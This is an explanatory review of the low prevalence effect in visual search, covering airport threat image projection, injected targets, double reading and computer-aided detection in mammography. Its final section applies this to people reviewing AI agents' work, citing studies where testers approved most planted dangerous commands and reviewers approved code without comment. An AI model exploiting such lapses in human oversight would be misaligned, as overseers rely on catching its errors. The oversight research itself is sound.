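Participants became no better at finding a target that never appeared in the probe trials, even though they searched longer before answering "no". This target had become slightly rarer, falling from 10% to 7.5% of displays, because all the extra displays contained the other target. If people respond to how common each target seems, injecting one kind of target could make them a little worse at finding another. The table shows a small drop in that direction, but it could easily be due to chance.

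In the third experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 people who searched displays of 24 letters. One target appeared in 80% of the probe trials and the other in 20%. Averaged over both targets, the hit rate rose from 68.0% in the control block to 75.6% with probe trials. Search errors, in which the eyes never landed on the target, fell from 17.8% to 12.5% of displays with a target. Identification errors, the remaining misses, fell from 14.2% to 11.9%, but this change was not reliable. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from people looking at targets they would otherwise not have looked at.

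In this experiment, the probe trials changed where people looked first. If the O was the common target in the probe trials, their first dozen or so looks at a target-free display went more often to Qs than to Ls. They looked at about the same number of letters before correctly answering "no" (about 16.8 with probe trials and 16.5 in the control block), and they took no longer to answer. Becker and colleagues conclude that probe trials work mainly through guidance, but they do not rule out a higher quitting threshold, since people took longer to answer "no" in the other three experiments.

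This experiment gives weaker evidence than the second that only the common probe target benefits. The hit rate for the less common probe target also rose reliably, and the two gains did not differ reliably. Still, guidance as the main cause explains why a target that never appeared in the probe trials gained nothing, because looking at Qs first doesn't improve a person's chance of finding a T.

The fourth experiment repeated the 80% and 20% split without eye tracking. Of the 81 participants, 43 received feedback on the probe trials, and for the other 38 these trials looked like any other. Averaged over both groups, the hit rate for the more common probe target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The rise for the less common one, from 66.9% to 69.9%, was not reliable. The gains did not differ reliably between the two groups, so feedback is not essential.

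Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because participants who received it found 75.1% of targets, compared with 68.0% for those who did not. But these averages include the control block, where nobody received feedback and which about half the participants did first. If feedback had caused the difference, it should have been larger in the block with probe trials, but it was not reliably larger. The group with feedback may simply have been better at the task. A more convincing reason to give feedback is that people without it missed about 30% of the targets in the probe trials, and targets they don't notice cannot make targets seem more common to them.

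The benefit may also last beyond the probe trials. In the control block of the fourth experiment, the two targets were equally common, but people were 0.12 seconds faster to find the one that was more common in their probe trials. If those who did the control block second were still looking for that target first, comparing the blocks understates the benefit.

The four experiments do not show whether probe trials also changed the criterion. Becker and colleagues infer higher sensitivity because hits rose without a reliable rise in false alarms, but false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d′ or c. Suppose the false-alarm rate in the control block of the fourth experiment was 0.2%. A more lenient criterion could then produce the whole rise in hits, from 70.5% to 78.9%, while raising the false-alarm rate to only 0.45%. With 120 ordinary target-free displays per block, that is about one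 extra false alarm for every three people, too few to detect reliably. The eye movements are better evidence for guidance, because a more lenient criterion does not explain why people looked at more of the targets.

Injection may therefore increase false alarms more in harder searches than it did here. It did so in both the 2007 bursts and Chen and Howe's second experiment, where observers could more easily mistake something else for a target.

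### Does TIP help screeners find real threats?

The evidence from airports is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and others in which detection rose at airports that introduced TIP, compared with airports that did not. Screeners also said TIP made the work more engaging. Other changes introduced with it, such as new training, could have contributed to the rise. American authorities restrict TIP performance data as sensitive security information, so independent researchers cannot easily find out which settings work best.

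TIP may increase screeners' motivation as well as perceived prevalence. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* cites research in other fields in which performance feedback increased motivation and improved performance on mental tasks. QinetiQ also lists motivation and vigilance among the benefits, but it earns money from the system. If TIP works partly through motivation, it could help screeners find threats not in the library, a benefit that the guidance explanation alone would not predict.

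Becker's second experiment suggests that the choice of threats in the library matters a great deal. At the European airport, knives made up about 15% of one library. With a threat from that library in 2.9% of bags, screeners would see an artificial knife in only about 0.4%. Injecting threats might not help screeners detect a newly designed weapon at all if the weapon looks unlike anything in the library. Becker and colleagues doubt that an airport could inject every kind of threat often enough.

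But many weapons have features in common, whereas Ts and Os do not. In the 2007 experiment, the bursts helped even though their guns and knives were different from those in the rest of the series. People can also direct their attention to a whole category of objects, so images of many kinds of weapon might make them look for weapons in general. Becker and colleagues raise this possibility but have not tested it.

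The timing of the artificial threats seems to matter less. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, advises that short bursts of them work as well as scattered ones, which agrees with Becker's first experiment. It also warns that the images may not yet look real enough to make screeners think threats are more common.

Even a realistic system could make screeners less suspicious of real threats. When screeners report a threat and learn that it is not artificial, they may assume the bag is harmless, because nearly every threat they have seen came from the software. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend frequent covert tests with real objects, which give screeners a reason to expect threats from passengers too.

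### Artificial threats that look artificial

Threat image projection (TIP) software inserts images of threats into X-ray images of bags at random positions, so it sometimes puts a bomb through the solid heel of a shoe or at an odd angle to a neatly packed laptop. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 images from an airport's TIP system. They found such artefacts in 24% of them and unlikely scenes, such as a gun in plain view on top of a small purse, in 26%. About a third of the images had at least one of these problems.

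If artefacts help screeners find the threat, the recorded hit rate will be too high. If screeners recognise the threats as artificial, they may also learn to look for artefacts instead of weapons.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, measured the first problem with 83 other screeners. Each screener saw a quarter of the same 600 images, some with the artificial threat and some without it, among ordinary bags. Threats that seemed to pass through another object were no easier to find. Screeners probably notice this kind of artefact only after they have seen the threat. The miss rate was about 6.5 percentage points lower for threats at an odd angle, perhaps because they stand out at a glance.

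Only about one image in six had a threat at an odd angle, so removing this artefact would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%. The estimate comes from comparing existing images, and assumes that the analysis correctly separated the effect of the angle from those of other features. The small increase suggests that screeners mostly find artificial threats by recognising them as threats. If they had relied on odd angles alone, they could have found only about one in six, rather than the 88% they did find.

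Bags with little in them inflate the hit rate far more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of these bags, the hit rate was about ten percentage points lower. A terrorist would presumably choose a full bag. The team recommends inserting fewer threats into nearly empty trays and more into moderately full bags. This would also reduce artefacts, which appeared in only 6% of images with at least moderately complex contents.

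Their experiment did not test whether screeners respond to an artificial threat as they would to a real one. A screener may find an inserted bomb without the help of an artefact, then realize it is fake because it passes through a shoe. The system records a genuine hit, but the screener may not come to expect more bombs in real luggage.

### Measuring detection with injected targets

Since the airport knows where it has put each artificial threat, it can count the misses, which it cannot do for real weapons. But the resulting hit rate is uncertain when the number of threats is small. Suppose a screener finds 40 of 50, or 80%. The standard error of a hit rate h measured with n targets is

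√(h(1 − h)/n)

which is 5.7 percentage points in this case. The Wilson method, a way of calculating intervals that works well for small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. With a threat in 2.9% of bags, it takes about 1,700 bags to collect those 50 results. Screeners at the European airport saw 345 artificial threats each in an average half-year, and a hit rate of 80% from that many has an interval of about 76% to 84%.

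This uncertainty matters when screeners can fail an assessment based on their hit rate. Suppose the pass mark is 75% and a screener's true hit rate is 80%. If the airport judges the screener on 50 artificial threats, the screener will fail by chance almost one time in five. With 345 threats, this would happen about one time in 100.

A different question is how well the results distinguish good screeners from weak ones. Psychologists call this reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences rather than chance. Buser and colleagues estimated it from almost 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners. They repeatedly split each screener's results into two halves at random and checked whether screeners who did well in one half also did well in the other. They then used the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a test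 k times as long as one with reliability r:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the first half-year, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 artificial threats per screener. Doubling this to 186 would raise reliability to about 0.82, by the formula with k = 2. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for an individual.

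By the eighth half-year, it took 189 artificial threats to reach a reliability of 0.7 and 324 to reach 0.8. About 82% of the screeners saw fewer than 324, so the airport had too little data to judge most of them at the recommended standard. So many were needed because the average hit rate had risen to over 90%, which left little difference between screeners' scores and made chance account for more of it. Hofer and Schwaninger had suspected the same problem in 2005, when they found reliable results for hold baggage but not for cabin baggage.

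The hit rate may have risen because screeners improved or because they came to know the library, and the data could not distinguish between the two explanations. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year, so an image could stay in use for years. If the two libraries, of about 250 items each, had no items in common, an average screener would see the same item about once every nine months. That seems too seldom to memorise every item, but full-time screeners would see them more often, and a distinctive bomb may be easy to remember. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

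TIP results also need to predict how well screeners find real objects. Buser and colleagues compared them with results from the covert tests mentioned earlier, in which the same airport's screeners found about 79% of the real objects. Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation above average (about the top sixth) had almost 50% higher odds of finding the object, which would mean a hit rate of about 85% on a test where the average screener scores 79%. An earlier study by Mitroff and others had found a moderate correlation between TIP results and covert tests in one dataset and none in another. Buser and colleagues' larger study makes it likely that the relationship is real, at least at this airport.

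Screeners found a larger share of the artificial threats than of the real objects, so a TIP score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons. The score is more useful for comparing screeners or tracking one over time, provided that the threats in the library do not become easier to find.

The TIP system at this airport also did not measure false alarms properly. It counted the bags that screeners rejected, but many contained oversized bottles of liquid or other items that screeners were right to stop. Without a false alarm rate, an airport cannot tell whether a screener with a high hit rate is good at recognising threats or just rejects many bags.

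A factory can use injected defects to estimate how many real ones its inspectors miss. Dividing the number of real defects they found by their hit rate for injected ones gives an estimate of the total. In the earlier example of the improved machines, inspectors rejected 30 defective items, and the old hit rate of 90% suggested that there had been only 33. If they now find 30 of 50 injected defects, or 60%, the estimate rises to 50, which is correct. But the 95% interval for the hit rate is 46% to 72%, so the estimate could be anywhere from about 41 to 65. It would also be too low if the injected defects were easier to see than the real ones. If inspectors found 80% of the injected defects but only 60% of the real ones, the estimate would be 38 instead of 50.

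Injecting many targets gives a more precise hit rate, but if it also makes people find more targets, that rate describes their performance only while injection continues and may fall when it stops. Injecting fewer targets disturbs normal work less, but measurement takes longer. If an airport put artificial threats in 0.5% of bags, a screener would have to check 10,000 bags to produce 50 results.

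## Other ways to reduce misses

Injection makes targets seem more common. Researchers have also tried to reduce misses without adding targets, but many early attempts failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several failed attempts from the 2007 experiments in which Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tested bursts. Observers did not find more rare targets when they had to answer more slowly, worked in pairs, saw some displays with several targets, or also looked for other, more common objects.

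Keeping people alert is unlikely to be enough either. *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, by Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, describes one of the 2007 experiments, in which observers made 1,700 searches. They rated themselves less and less alert as the session went on, but their scores on a separate test of attention did not fall. Wolfe and colleagues concluded that tiredness alone does not explain the extra misses.

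A remedy can also reduce misses without reducing the low prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues report that people found more targets overall when Miyazaki filmed them searching, but the gap between rare and common targets did not shrink. In airports and hospitals, where targets are always rare, finding more of them matters more than narrowing that gap.

### Making people search longer

The low prevalence effect persisted when Wolfe's laboratory gave people "speeding tickets" and when Rich and colleagues made people wait a minimum time before answering. A forced delay should help if people miss rare targets because they stop too soon, but they may have waited without searching, as Fleck and Mitroff suspected.

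In 2010, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe tried splitting up the display. Observers looking for a T among Ls saw half the letters first and the other half a second later. The two halves were on different sides of the screen in one version and intermixed in the other. Neither version helped observers find more of the rare targets.

During searches, two teams used eye tracking to show people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Becker and colleagues report that this did not make the searches more thorough or reduce the low prevalence effect. If people stopped early because they had lost track of where they had looked, the information should have helped. They may instead have known they had not searched everything and decided the rest was not worth the time.

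Highlighting the items themselves can work better. *Errors in visual search* found that marking every item's position reduced misses, mainly of targets that were hard to see, but made searches slower. Highlighting random positions did not help, nor did a window that moved across the display in a spiral.

### Making people readier to say "target"

Schwark and colleagues falsely told observers that they had missed a target after 20% of their correct "no target" answers. At 2% prevalence, such reports would make targets seem to appear in about 22% of displays. Observers found more real targets but also raised more false alarms. They also won and lost points for their answers, so the false reports may not have caused the whole change.

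In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) repeated the test without points. Sixty volunteers with no medical training each searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. One group repeatedly read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%. These volunteers missed fewer cancers than a group that received no messages, and they searched target-free images for longer. They also raised more false alarms. Their criterion became more lenient, while d′ did not change reliably. Another group read that they were missing only about 16%, and this message had no reliable effect on their errors.

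In a second experiment, the messages also told volunteers that they made errors on about 17% of "absent trials", compared with 5% for most people. These volunteers did not miss reliably fewer cancers than people who received no messages, and they raised more false alarms, even though the messages should have made them more careful about false alarms. Some may not have realised that an error on an absent trial meant a false alarm.

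A hospital would struggle to use false feedback for long. It would have to keep misleading its radiologists, and those who found out might stop trusting genuine feedback too.

Kunar and colleagues also tried honest ways of motivating people. Volunteers who signed a pledge to search as well as they could missed fewer Ts among Ls and had a higher d′. The pledge made no difference when the images were mammograms, perhaps because people already took a search for cancer seriously. But volunteers missed fewer cancers after reading a text that stressed the danger of a wrong diagnosis and said their work might help save lives. Their false alarm rate was about the same as that of people who read a neutral text.

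Each of these groups had only 20 people, and each person saw only 20 targets. The experiments had no condition in which targets were common, so they show that motivation can reduce misses at 4% prevalence, but not that it reduces the low prevalence effect. Professional screeners already know why their work matters, so a reminder may help them less.

Rewards are a more direct way to change the criterion, because when people are paid more for finding a target, they lose more by missing one. Navalpakkam and others found that a higher reward for hits could restore detection of rare targets, but two later studies contradicted this.

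Those studies mostly used a single target, whereas airport screeners look for several at once. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) therefore had people look for three targets of differing rarity under a time limit. Each experiment had 36 online participants, who earned points that counted as entries in a £25 lottery. When rarer targets were worth more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets were worth the same, but prevalence still had a stronger influence than reward.

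Rewards may work only while they remain in place. In *The Role of Selection History in Low-Prevalence Visual Search*, Smith (2021) rewarded people for a particular feature and then had them search without rewards. The earlier rewards did not reduce the low prevalence effect. The effect did shrink when people kept the rare target in mind while they searched, as expected if rarity weakens guidance. But airport screeners have to look for far more kinds of weapon than anyone can keep in mind.

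### Asking which item looks most like the target

In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues ran three experiments with about 40 adults each. They asked people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target was there. When a display contained a target, people often picked it. Becker and colleagues report that the method removed the low prevalence effect completely.

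The new question removes the option of answering "no", so people cannot give up without choosing something, and they do not have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to report a target. But they also have to pick something when there is no target. At 1% prevalence, a screener who worked this way would flag every bag, and 99 of every 100 items picked would be harmless.

Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second step. After picking the item most similar to the target, people said whether it was actually a target. The low prevalence effect returned in this second answer. This suggests that rarity makes people reject targets even after picking them out, an error that a longer search would not prevent.

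The first step could still be useful if someone else made the final decision. That person would examine only one object per bag, but would see targets just as rarely and might therefore reject them too.

### A second reader

A second reader may catch targets the first one missed, but this helps less when both tend to miss the same ones. If two readers each miss 30% of cancers, both will miss the same cancer only 9% of the time if their misses are independent, but the second reader adds nothing if both always miss the same hard cancers. In *Errors in visual search*, people missed hard targets more consistently than clearly visible ones, so a second reader should help most with targets that are easy to see.

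A second reader also adds false alarms. If each reader wrongly reports 3% of healthy patients, and one report is enough to recall a patient, up to 6% of healthy patients will be recalled.

Kunar and colleagues write that pairs of searchers in the 2007 test missed slightly fewer weapons, but Becker and colleagues cite the same work as showing that a second searcher does not reduce the low prevalence effect. Kunar and colleagues point out that the observers in 2007 could not correct hasty key presses, which may have hidden some of the benefit of searching in pairs.

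In some experiments, volunteers could correct such slips. Pairs missed substantially fewer cancers in mammograms than people working alone, whether they sat together or in separate rooms. Pairs in the same room became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, while pairs in separate rooms only became more willing to report a cancer. If the separate readers' errors had been fully independent, their combined ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue should also have improved, so they were probably missing some of the same cancers.

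Clinical studies of breast screening also seem to disagree. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screens in which the second radiologist did not know the first one's decision. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* compares the two methods for 28,636 women, and *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* estimates how eight radiologists would have performed in various pairs. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

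| Study | Cancers found per 1,000, one reader | Cancers found per 1,000, two readers | Women recalled, one reader | Women recalled, two readers | Extra false alarms per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* | 6.2 | 7.0 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 6.5 |
| *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.6% | 4.8% | 3 |
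| *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* | 4.6 | 5.0 | 1.24% | 1.36% | 3 |

Only the first study reports a statistically reliable increase in the number of cancers found. The other two seem to have used a test meant for separate groups of women, one with a single reader and one with two. But the counts for one and two readers come from the same women, so the extra cancers are ones that a single reader would have missed. The three studies therefore agree better than their significance tests suggest.

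The studies disagree more about how many of the missed cancers a second reader catches. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, a second reader raised the share of cancers found from 87.8% to 94.8%, catching more than half of those the first had missed. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a second reader raised the share only from 63.9% to 68.6%, catching about one in eight of the missed cancers. The studies may have counted different cancers as missed. A cancer that causes symptoms a year after screening may not have been visible on the mammogram, and then no reader could have found it.

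Double reading led to more cancers found and fewer women recalled in a 2008 meta-analysis by Taylor and Potts, cited by Kunar and colleagues. Recalls can fall if a third reader or a discussion settles disagreements, because some of one reader's false alarms are then overruled.

Changing the order of the cases does not seem to reduce misses. In a British trial with more than a million women, some pairs of readers went through each batch in opposite orders, so that they would not both be tired when they reached the same cases. They found no more cancers than pairs who read in the same order.

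Two people can also look for different types of target. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite an experiment by Menneer and others in which people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for one type than when one person looked for every type. At an airport, one screener could look only for bombs while another looked for everything else, though this still takes two people.

### Marks from a computer

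Software could do some of the second reader's work more cheaply. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious places on a medical image for a radiologist to check. In 2017, Kunar and colleagues tested what happens when the software is wrong and cancers are rare. Twenty-four volunteers searched 5,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of these, was in the wrong place in 20, and was absent in the other 20. About a quarter of the cancer-free images had a box.

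These volunteers looked for one particular cancer they had learned to recognise. In a later experiment, others looked for a range of masses, some cancerous and some benign. The table shows the results at low prevalence. The totals with software are calculated from the averages and assume that the boxes were right and wrong at the same rates in both experiments. The figures without software come from separate groups of 24 volunteers in the first experiment and from a further experiment with the range of masses.

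| Result | One known cancer | Range of masses |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, box on the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Cancers missed, box elsewhere | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| Cancers missed, no box | 25.8% | 16.3% |
| All cancers missed, with software | 11.5% | 9.9% |
| All cancers missed, without software | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| False alarms, with software | 2.2% | 36% |
| False alarms, without software | 0.2% | 13% |

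With one known cancer, the software did not reduce misses overall, because the extra misses among cancers it left unmarked or marked wrongly offset the reduction among those it marked correctly. At these miss rates, software would have to mark more than about 69% of cancers correctly to reduce misses overall. Kunar and colleagues cite estimates of 57% to 85% for real systems.

With a range of masses, the software halved the misses but nearly tripled the false alarms. Calculated sensitivity (d′) fell from about 2.0 to 1.7, and the criterion (c) fell from 0.14 to −0.46. The volunteers seem to have become more willing to report a cancer without getting better at recognising one.

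Kunar and colleagues attribute the poorer detection of unmarked cancers to overreliance on the software. The volunteers also had a good reason to search unmarked images less carefully. In the experiment with one known cancer, 80 of the 1,250 images with a box contained a cancer (6.4%), compared with 20 of the 3,750 images without a box (about 0.5%). The rate across all the images was 2%, so cancers were even rarer than usual in the images without a box.

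The timing of computer-aided detection marks can affect both misses and false alarms. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), volunteers searched mammograms, 10% of which showed cancer. When the marks appeared with the image, volunteers missed 26% of cancers and raised false alarms on 30% of healthy images. When they could choose whether to see the marks after giving a first answer, they missed 32% of cancers but raised false alarms on 17% of healthy images. They asked for the marks on 34% of images, and not reliably more often when there was a cancer.

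In Kunar's second experiment, the marks always appeared after the first answer. Volunteers missed fewer cancers than when the marks were there from the start, with no increase in false alarms. This order requires two answers for every image and may make people careless in their first search, because they expect the software to catch what they miss. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and others in which people looked at less of the image when they knew marks would follow.

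American rules already require radiologists to look at the image first without the software's marks. Even so, Kunar describes the software's benefit in clinics as small. The wording of the software's yes-or-no recommendations may also matter, since *The message matters* reports that changing it affects how well people detect rare cancers.

Software may still be a reasonable substitute for a second reader. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* reviews a trial of 28,204 women by Gilbert and others. One reader with software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers found 7.06. The single reader with software recalled 3.9% of the women and two readers recalled 3.4%, a difference of about five women per 1,000. The readers were experienced, and the software analysed scanned film in 2006 and 2007, so the result may not apply to less experienced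 readers or newer systems.

### Letting AI sort the cases

AI can also choose which cases people read. Suppose a screening programme has 10,000 cases, 60 of them with cancer, and an AI system sets aside 6,000 as low-risk. If two of those 6,000 have cancer, the readers see 58 cancers in 4,000 cases. Prevalence rises from 0.6% to 1.45%, and the readers have 60% fewer cases to read. Injection also raises prevalence, but it gives readers more cases to read.

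If nobody reads the cases that were set aside, the two cancers among them will be missed. Readers with a miss rate of 30% would miss 18 of the 60 cancers without sorting. If their miss rate stayed the same after sorting, they would miss about 17 of the remaining 58, which brings the total to about 19 with the two set aside. Sorting therefore reduces misses only if the readers' miss rate falls below about 28%.

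The higher prevalence could achieve this by lowering the prevalence term in the formula for the best criterion, ln((1 − p)/p), from 5.1 to 4.2. In the laboratory, people shifted their criterion about two-thirds as far as would be best. If readers with a d′ of 2 did the same here, their miss rate would fall from 30% to about 21%, and total missed cancers from 18 to 14. Their false alarm rate would rise from 7% to 12%, but they would read far fewer healthy cases, so false alarms would fall from about 700 to 470.

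This calculation assumes that the remaining cases are no harder than the full set. In practice, the AI system would set aside the mammograms that look most clearly healthy and leave the confusing ones, which would lower d′. The readers might also keep their old criterion unless they learned, through feedback or an announcement, that cancer had become more common in the cases they read.

Setting aside more cases raises prevalence further, but it risks setting aside more cancers, which are then certain to be missed. If the system set aside 8,000 cases with ten cancers among them, prevalence in the rest would be 2.5%. Sorting would then reduce total misses only if readers missed fewer than 16% of the cancers in the remaining cases.

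A programme could have one reader read the low-risk cases and two read the others. But the single reader would be looking for two cancers in 6,000 cases, a prevalence of 0.03%. At a false alarm rate of 7%, this reader would recall about 420 healthy women to find at most two cancers. A stricter reader would recall fewer healthy women but would be more likely to miss both cancers.

It is also hard to check how many cancers such a system sets aside. If one in 3,000 low-risk cases has cancer, a sample of 3,000 would contain only one cancer on average, and the person checking the sample might miss it.

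### Choosing people who search well

Some people are much better than others at finding rare targets. Of the 40 people Schwark and others tested, three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. People with more working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds, found more targets and took longer to answer "no".

Peltier and Becker looked for tests that an employer could use to identify good searchers. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 students searched for a T among offset Ls at 10% and 50% prevalence. They also took tests of visual working memory, sustained attention and control of attention, and filled in a short personality questionnaire. Peltier and Becker scored each search task by subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate.

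Five measures together explained more than half of the variation in scores at 10% prevalence. The score at 50% prevalence was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.67, and explained about 45% of the variation on its own. The correlations for working memory and the two attention tests were only 0.28 or 0.29. The evidence for the fifth measure, introversion, is weaker because the correlation with extraversion alone was not reliable.

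A short test with common targets can reveal a good deal about how someone will perform when targets are rare. The high-prevalence task had only 54 searches after the practice trials. Measuring performance directly at the prevalence of breast cancer would take thousands of searches.

If scores follow a bell curve, selecting the third of students with the best scores at 50% prevalence would raise the average score at 10% prevalence from 40% to about 56%. These students would also take about half a second longer than the average of 4.9 seconds to clear a display. People who found more of the rare targets generally searched for longer (a correlation of 0.79), so selection partly works by choosing people who don't give up quickly. Older adults also show a smaller low prevalence effect, which Kunar and colleagues attribute to their higher quitting threshold.

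An employer should expect a smaller gain. The students did all the tests in one session, so tiredness or low motivation could have lowered a student's scores on several of them. Working screeners have already passed training and certification tests, so they probably differ less from one another than the students did. The study also did not test whether people who are good at finding a T are good at finding a gun in a suitcase or a tumour in a mammogram. An employer could check this by testing applicants on images from the job and comparing their scores with how many injected targets they later find at work.

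## Reviewing AI agents' work when errors are uncommon

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to work through a task in several steps, such as searching files, running commands and editing code, without a person directing each step. People review its work at two points. The agent may ask a person to approve a command before running it, and a person may check the finished code or document. In software development, finished work usually arrives as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that another developer can comment on, reject or merge into the program.

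If most of an agent's work is correct, its errors are rare targets in the reviewer's search. Approving a faulty item is a miss, and objecting to a correct one is a false alarm.

Prevalence depends on what counts as an item. If every pull request has 100 lines and one in ten contains a single faulty line, the prevalence is 10% for pull requests but 0.1% for lines. The rates below are for whole pull requests, commands or drafts.

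### Rare phishing emails

The closest evidence on rarity outside image search comes from phishing, emails that attackers send to trick people into giving away information or opening harmful files. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), people handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, in a simulated clerical job involving sensitive personal information. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell with the logarithm of prevalence, as it did in the Airport Scanner game.

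This task resembles agent review more than a baggage search does, because people have to read a plausible message and decide whether something is wrong with it. But the experiment had only 33 participants, all of them students, according to the security software company Kaspersky. If a third of them worked at each prevalence, the result for 1% comes from 11 people who saw three attacks each. Three prevalences are also too few to show that the decline is logarithmic.

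Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which automation removes most attacks and people become more likely to miss the rest. The same could happen to reviewers as agents improve, or as automated checks remove more errors before a person sees the work.

### What human reviewers catch

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Researchers had planted errors in about a quarter of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion (c) of about 0.7. They caught 29% of the errors when the planted rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off.

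*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and others in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small errors with large consequences when they read a long list of the agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

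People can therefore miss many AI errors even when errors are common. These studies did not compare different error rates, so they cannot show whether people would miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test, in which errors were rare. While 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the experimenters changed the text of one permission request per session to show a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused these commands only 13.6% of the time, whereas an automatic classifier blocked 89% of them. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was replacing most permission requests with that classifier when it published the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had less to lose from a destructive command than developers normally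 would.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop could be a low prevalence effect, since a long run of safe requests makes danger seem rare. But tiredness and the habit of clicking "approve" also grow during a session. To separate these causes, experimenters would have to compare sessions of equal length with different numbers of dangerous commands. A long run of safe requests in the same session cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. However, testers may have arrived expecting safe requests if they had mostly seen safe ones when using such tools before.

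People could also catch a smaller share of dangerous commands if they reviewed only the commands that the classifier had let through. Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that it blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 that it missed (5%). Dangerous commands would be rarer after such a filter, and those remaining would probably be harder to recognise.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. Some worked without AI, and the others received recommendations from a perfect, a high-performing or a lower-performing AI. Recruiters with better AI put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately than those with worse AI.

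This is stronger than a low prevalence effect, because better recommendations led to worse decisions overall. However, Dell'Acqua scored the recruiters' decisions about applicants, not the share of the AI's wrong recommendations they caught. The recruiters also knew which kind of AI they had, so its reputation may have mattered more than how often they saw it make a mistake. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how many errors people saw and measured how much they then wanted to use the AI, but did not measure how well they detected errors.

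No published study seems to have isolated the effect of error prevalence on people reviewing agents' work. Researchers could test this directly by hiding the same faulty items among different numbers of sound ones, as in the luggage experiments. But if each pull request took ten minutes to review, each reviewer would need over 330 hours to see 20 errors at 1% prevalence. Permission requests would be much easier to study because each takes only seconds to review.

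### Approvals and workload

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that many approve without reading. The approval rate alone cannot show this, because if 99% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully than commands, or plans may need changing more often. If plans do need changing more often, that could also keep people reading them.

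Code reviewers have more to check than before. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

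The company partly replaced human review with automated review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved twice as many without comment.

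These changes could let more errors past human reviewers even if the rarity of errors didn't affect how well reviewers spot them. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the pull requests they review. If they review 89% of pull requests, they catch 53% of all errors, and if they review 68%, they catch 41%. The loss would be smaller if the unreviewed pull requests were the safest ones, and automated review may make up for some of it.

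He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but both measures can only capture errors that somebody has found. The study does not report how many errors the original changes contained, so it provides no miss rate.

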